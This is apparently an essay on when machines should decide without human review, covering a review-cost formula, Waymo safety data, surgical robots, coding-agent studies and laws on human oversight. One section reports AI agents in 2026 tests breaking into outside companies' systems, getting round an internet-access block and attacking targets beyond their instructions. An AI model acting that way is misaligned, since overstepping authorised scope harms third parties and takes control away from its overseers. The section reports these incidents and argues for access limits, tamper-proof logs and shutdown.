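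Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's ability and from the range of things it can do. A program that can only do sums, for example, may run all day without supervision. The level of autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, because an agent that sorts post at level 5 is safer than one that prescribes drugs at level 3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the agents they build, adopts the five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones. But a single level for the whole agent has the same weakness as the 1978 scale, so a hospital would do better to set a level for each function.

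### When a review is worth its cost

For the decision itself, a hospital can compare what a doctor's review costs with what it saves. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one case, *L* the loss from one error, and Δ the amount by which review lowers the error rate. Review saves Δ × *L* per case on average, so it is worth paying for when:

*L* > *c*/Δ

The doctor who reversed 40% of a machine's wrong decisions and 3% of its right ones lowered its error rate from 20% to 14.4%, a fall of 5.6 percentage points. If each review costs 5 euros, the threshold is 5/0.056, or about 89 euros. Over 1,000 patients, the hospital would spend 5,000 euros to prevent 56 errors, which is 89 euros for each. It should then let the machine book nurses' visits unchecked if a wrong booking costs 60 euros, but pay for a review of discharges, where a mistake can cost thousands. (This assumes that she is equally good at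 reviewing both.)

The threshold rises quickly as the machine improves. With the same doctor, it is about 385 euros when the machine is wrong 10% of the time and more than 1,100 euros at 8%. Below about 7%, her review adds more errors than it removes, so no loss is large enough to justify it under this rule. Reviewing only the machine's low-confidence cases can still be worthwhile. In the earlier example, where the machine was wrong in 17% of those cases, her review lowers their error rate by 4.3 percentage points, which gives a threshold of about 116 euros.

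### What the rule omits

The rule puts a high price on a death. Even someone who accepts that should consider whether a choice can be reversed. If the doctor keeps the man in overnight, she can still send him home tomorrow, but she can't reconsider if she sends him home and he dies. When two options have similar expected costs, that is a reason to prefer the reversible one. It is also a reason to make actions reversible where possible. For example, a nurse's phone call the next morning may catch a problem before it becomes a disaster and remove the need for a review.

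An annual average also doesn't show whether errors happen all at once. Suppose a machine wrongly discharges 100 patients a year. If about two of these mistakes happen each week, the emergency department can treat the patients who come back. If a faulty update causes all 100 on one Monday, the average is the same, but the department may not be able to cope. Twenty copies of a program can easily make the same new mistake on the same morning, which rarely happens with 20 doctors.

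Both *p*, the machine's error rate, and Δ come from past cases, so they are reliable only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones. In the first weeks of a new epidemic, the machine might be wrong far more often than its record suggests. The reviewer might be too, but she may know that something has changed. A hospital can allow for this by granting autonomy only under stated conditions and withdrawing it when those conditions no longer hold.

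The rule accounts for speed only if someone includes it. When a patient waits two hours for a doctor's approval, the cost of review, *c*, includes that wait as well as the doctor's wages. Δ shrinks if the doctor has too little time to think. In a military example from The Straits Times, systems that leave the final decision to people can still greatly increase the number of targets and cut the time for each to minutes or seconds. Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high automation of decisions in some emergencies, where nobody can respond fast enough.

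Adjusting the numbers doesn't determine who will answer for the result. A hospital might reasonably pay for a review that prevents no errors, because it wants a doctor who can explain the decision to the man's daughter. But then it should give that doctor the time to examine him and the power to decide. Otherwise, it could hold the manager who chose the machine accountable, since that manager may be more responsible for the result.

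### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi performs all four functions without a person's approval, but only in certain places and conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American service. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human driving in the same areas. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with 0.21.

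Waymo has an interest in these figures, so the adjustments behind them matter. Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human benchmarks differ. Waymo's own injury rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

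The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, the institute's researchers took 736 reports of crashes involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and estimated that police would have recorded 22% of them if a person had been driving. These included 64 crashes by Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

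Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re did another comparison using insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results.

| Who compared | Driverless miles | What they counted | Waymo against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a death or serious injury | 95% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
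| Insurance Institute | about 50 million | Crashes with any injury | 81% fewer |
| Insurance Institute | about 50 million | Crashes police would have recorded | 68% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |
| Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims for injury, against recent car models only | 90% fewer |

The last row shows that the gap hardly changed when the insurers' benchmark included only recent models with modern driver assistance. This addresses part of an objection reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Critics say that the average human driver's car may be old, so the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. They also mention that the average includes distracted drivers. Including them seems fair when a city is deciding whether to allow the taxis, since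 distracted people do drive. But a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a comparison with careful drivers, which none of these studies makes.

Waymo and the Insurance Institute agree on injuries, which is reassuring, though the institute also got its mileage figures from Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but generally not mileage, and only Waymo volunteered it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes automated and human-driven cars have, which requires no mileage data but can't show whether either kind of car crashes less. So there is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers where they operate, but very little evidence about its competitors' cars. Even Waymo has driven too few miles to compare deaths reliably, because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

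The cost rule suggests that a safety driver would be a poor investment. Suppose the driver costs $25 an hour, the car averages 15 miles an hour, and the driver prevents half of the remaining injury crashes. That last assumption is generous, because people are bad at watching for rare events. Over a million miles, Waymo would pay about $1.7 million to prevent a third of an injury crash, or about $5 million per crash prevented, and most of the injuries are minor.

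Faults that affect many cars together are a better reason for caution. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but some first sent a request to remote staff to confirm this. The staff could handle requests from single cars, but so many arrived at once that they fell behind, and stopped cars added to the congestion. The Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Waymo suspended its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. It withdrew autonomy only on freeways, and did so without waiting for crashes at such sites in Phoenix.

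According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall crash figures can be used as public relations and to play down rare cases and blocked streets. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the averages are wrong. Starting in July 2026, a Californian law lets police send a notice to the manufacturer when there is no driver to fine.

### Surgical robots

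Most surgical robots make no decisions. With the da Vinci system, which American regulators cleared for general surgery in 2000, a surgeon sits at a console and moves two controls. The system filters out the tremor in her hands, and instruments inside the patient copy her movements on a smaller scale. It does not correct her judgement, so if she chooses the wrong duct, the robot cuts it. Since the 1990s, some machines have also cut bone themselves, for example by carving a cavity in a thigh bone to fit an artificial hip, following a plan that the surgeon has approved. Bone suits this because it keeps its shape and a clamp can hold it still, whereas soft tissue stretches and slips as the instruments touch it.

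In 2025 Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere reported that their robot had carried out a central part of a gallbladder removal, closing a duct and an artery with clips and then cutting them. One neural network used the camera images to choose the next step, or a correction if the last one had gone wrong, and gave it as an instruction in plain English. A second network turned the instruction and the images into movements. Both had learned from recordings of people performing the steps on gallbladders from dead pigs. The robot completed all 17 steps without help on each of eight new gallbladders, but took longer than an expert surgeon.

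The robot had to cope with differences in anatomy that no stated rule covered, so by the definition used here it exercised some judgement. But eight successes are too few to show how often it would fail. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, so showing with similar confidence that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury. The tissue was also dead, so it didn't bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

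A surgeon's supervision would easily pay for itself at this stage. If it cost 500 euros per operation and prevented one serious injury in every 100 operations, it would cost 50,000 euros per injury prevented, and a damaged bile duct can mean repeated operations and years of illness. But watching the whole procedure with a hand near the stop button is a bad form of supervision, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Surgeons who injure the bile duct have usually mistaken it for the smaller duct they meant to cut. It might be better for the robot to expose the ducts and then wait while the surgeon confirms which is which. She would make that judgement just before the irreversible step, and the robot could then place the clips.

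### Software agents

Programmers have gone further than surgeons in handing over decisions, partly because they can undo most of what an agent does to their code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action unless the user switches this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched approval off in about 20% of them, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session.

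Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic thinks experienced users had changed how they supervised the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On the five-level scale, experienced users move towards the role of observer but keep the power to take over.

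That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. A turn that runs without stopping for approval may last longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up after ten. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same numbers less favourably, stressing how little more the experienced users intervene. Most importantly, the study doesn't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and an experienced user who had become careless would also approve everything.

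Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced, which could complete some tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things. The five-hour figure is also a task length at which the model succeeds only half the time, which gives people good reason to keep checking its work.

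The study's estimate of how many actions are irreversible is more useful for deciding how much autonomy to grant. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that couldn't be undone. A user who had to approve all 100 would waste attention on the reversible ones, and might well be too tired to check the email before approving it. It makes more sense to let the agent edit files freely and require approval before it sends a message, makes a payment or deletes something. Claude classified the actions without seeing everything the customers' systems did, so 0.8% is only a rough estimate.

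Ordinary chatbot users also keep more control when more is at stake. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's website. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them. The AI did most of the work alone in 18% of conversations, but in 59% of those about making presentations. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for the most serious, and the share of people who used the answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%.

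A model classified these conversations too. The researchers first compared its labels with their own on ten conversations for each feature, and 56% matched. They then revised its instructions until all its labels for those same conversations matched theirs, which is weak evidence that it labelled the other quarter of a million correctly. The data also leave out Claude Code, so they show how people behave when a model can only give them text that they must act on themselves.

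### Agents that exceed their authority

A user who gradually stops checking an agent usually judges it by how well it does its tasks. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that this can be misleading. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test that should have stayed isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions.

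The agents were competent, since breaking into a well-defended company takes skill and coordinating hundreds of agents to do it takes more. They failed by going beyond what anyone had authorised. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's newer model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than the older one, so greater skill evidently doesn't solve the problem. Later that month OpenAI shelved the release of another model that had not reliably kept to its authorised scope.

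These were tests and training runs, in some of which the agents were asked to hack, and an agent that books nurses' visits has much less reason or opportunity to break into anything. But the cost rule would miss this risk in any setting, because its error rate counts only wrong answers. An agent can earn its user's trust by getting every answer right while using methods the user would have forbidden. Wiener's fear of machines that pursue the goals people give them fits these cases better than doubts about whether machines can judge.

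Instructions alone are therefore a poor limit. A hospital that doesn't want an agent to read the psychiatric records should withhold the password as well as tell the agent not to look. It should also keep a log that the agent can't alter, because a person who sees only the finished discharge letter can't tell what the agent did to write it. Isolation can fail too, as it did in July, so a hospital needs a way to shut the agent down without its cooperation.

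### What the law reserves for people

Several legal rules require a person to be involved even when the cost rule would not justify it. These rules rest on different arguments, and better machines would weaken only some of those arguments.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgement beforehand, by deciding where to use a weapon, for how long and against what. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, though many people think it does. It requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials. Some weapons are exempt from that approval, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to answer one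 by one. The directive therefore combines an argument about reliability with one about responsibility. A more accurate weapon would satisfy the first, but the people who use it would still have to obey the laws of war.

Governments discussed a wider agreement at the United Nations in Geneva in March 2026, and again at the end of August. A draft text called for human judgement and control suited to the context. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Supporters of a treaty have different objections. Some doubt that a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian or notice a surrender, and trials could in principle prove them wrong. Others, like Weizenbaum, hold that a machine should not make some decisions, however well it makes them, and they think the decision to kill a person is one. Sparrow adds that somebody must be responsible for the killing. The directive's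 idea of judgement exercised in advance might satisfy Sparrow if the commander could foresee well enough what the weapon would do, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person should decide on each death.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, mainly by relying on people to catch mistakes. Makers of high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which helps only if they don't both make the same mistake.

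The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Legislators could use the delay to measure how many errors reviewers catch, if catching errors is the argument for having them.

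The case for California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone depends less on accuracy. A program might correctly predict that a warehouse worker will miss his targets next month, but he can still object that nobody asked about his broken wrist and that nobody will defend the decision to him in person. A better system might ask for the missing information, but the second objection is about responsibility.

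The word "alone" makes the Californian rule easy to satisfy in form, because a manager who approves a list of dismissals without reading it has still taken part in each one. European data protection law has faced the same problem, since it restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. The Californian ban would change very little if a court asked only whether a manager had signed, but a court that read "alone" as the EU court read "solely" would ask what the manager contributed.

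### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks these rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what most of the policies ask. People follow bad advice from machines, and when they overrule it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Because the policies assume this oversight works, they legitimise poor systems. An agency can buy a tool it couldn't otherwise defend, add an official who may override it, and tell the public that a person is in charge. If the tool does harm, the official takes the blame for the agency's decision to use it.

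Much of the evidence on reviewers supports him. Most of the bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the doctor in the formula made a good machine slightly worse. The Straits Times similarly says that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. A hospital that knows nobody is checking its machine's decisions will probably test the machine more thoroughly before letting it discharge anyone.

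Rather than simply remove the person, Green wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to provide evidence that its reviewers can do the job it gives them. The public or its representatives could then reject the plan. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

Defenders of required oversight can reply that a weak safeguard may be better than none while people develop better ones. Without any rule, an agency might use the same poor tool with nobody able to stop it. They can also point out that oversight sometimes works. Some judges improved on the algorithm, Swedish radiologists found more cancers when the AI helped decide which X-rays needed two readers, and people who found out whether they had been right rejected more of a chatbot's errors. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers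 with the necessary competence, training and authority, which at least rules out overseers who are plainly unable to challenge the system.

This reply shows that Green's conclusion does not hold for every form of oversight, but it doesn't answer his main complaint. In the examples that worked, somebody measured the results, and the AI Act does not make organisations prove that their overseers reduce errors. When a law justifies oversight by the errors it will catch, Green seems right to demand evidence. A hospital could provide it fairly cheaply. Before telling patients that a doctor checks every discharge, it could have doctors review a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, including some that the machine got wrong.

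His objection is weaker when the purpose is to give people someone who answers for the decision. A dismissed worker may be owed a conversation with his manager even if the manager is no better than the program at predicting next month's output. But the manager can answer for the dismissal only if she knows the reasons for it and could have refused. If the company gives her 40 names to approve before lunch, her review won't improve the decision, and she won't be able to explain it to the worker.
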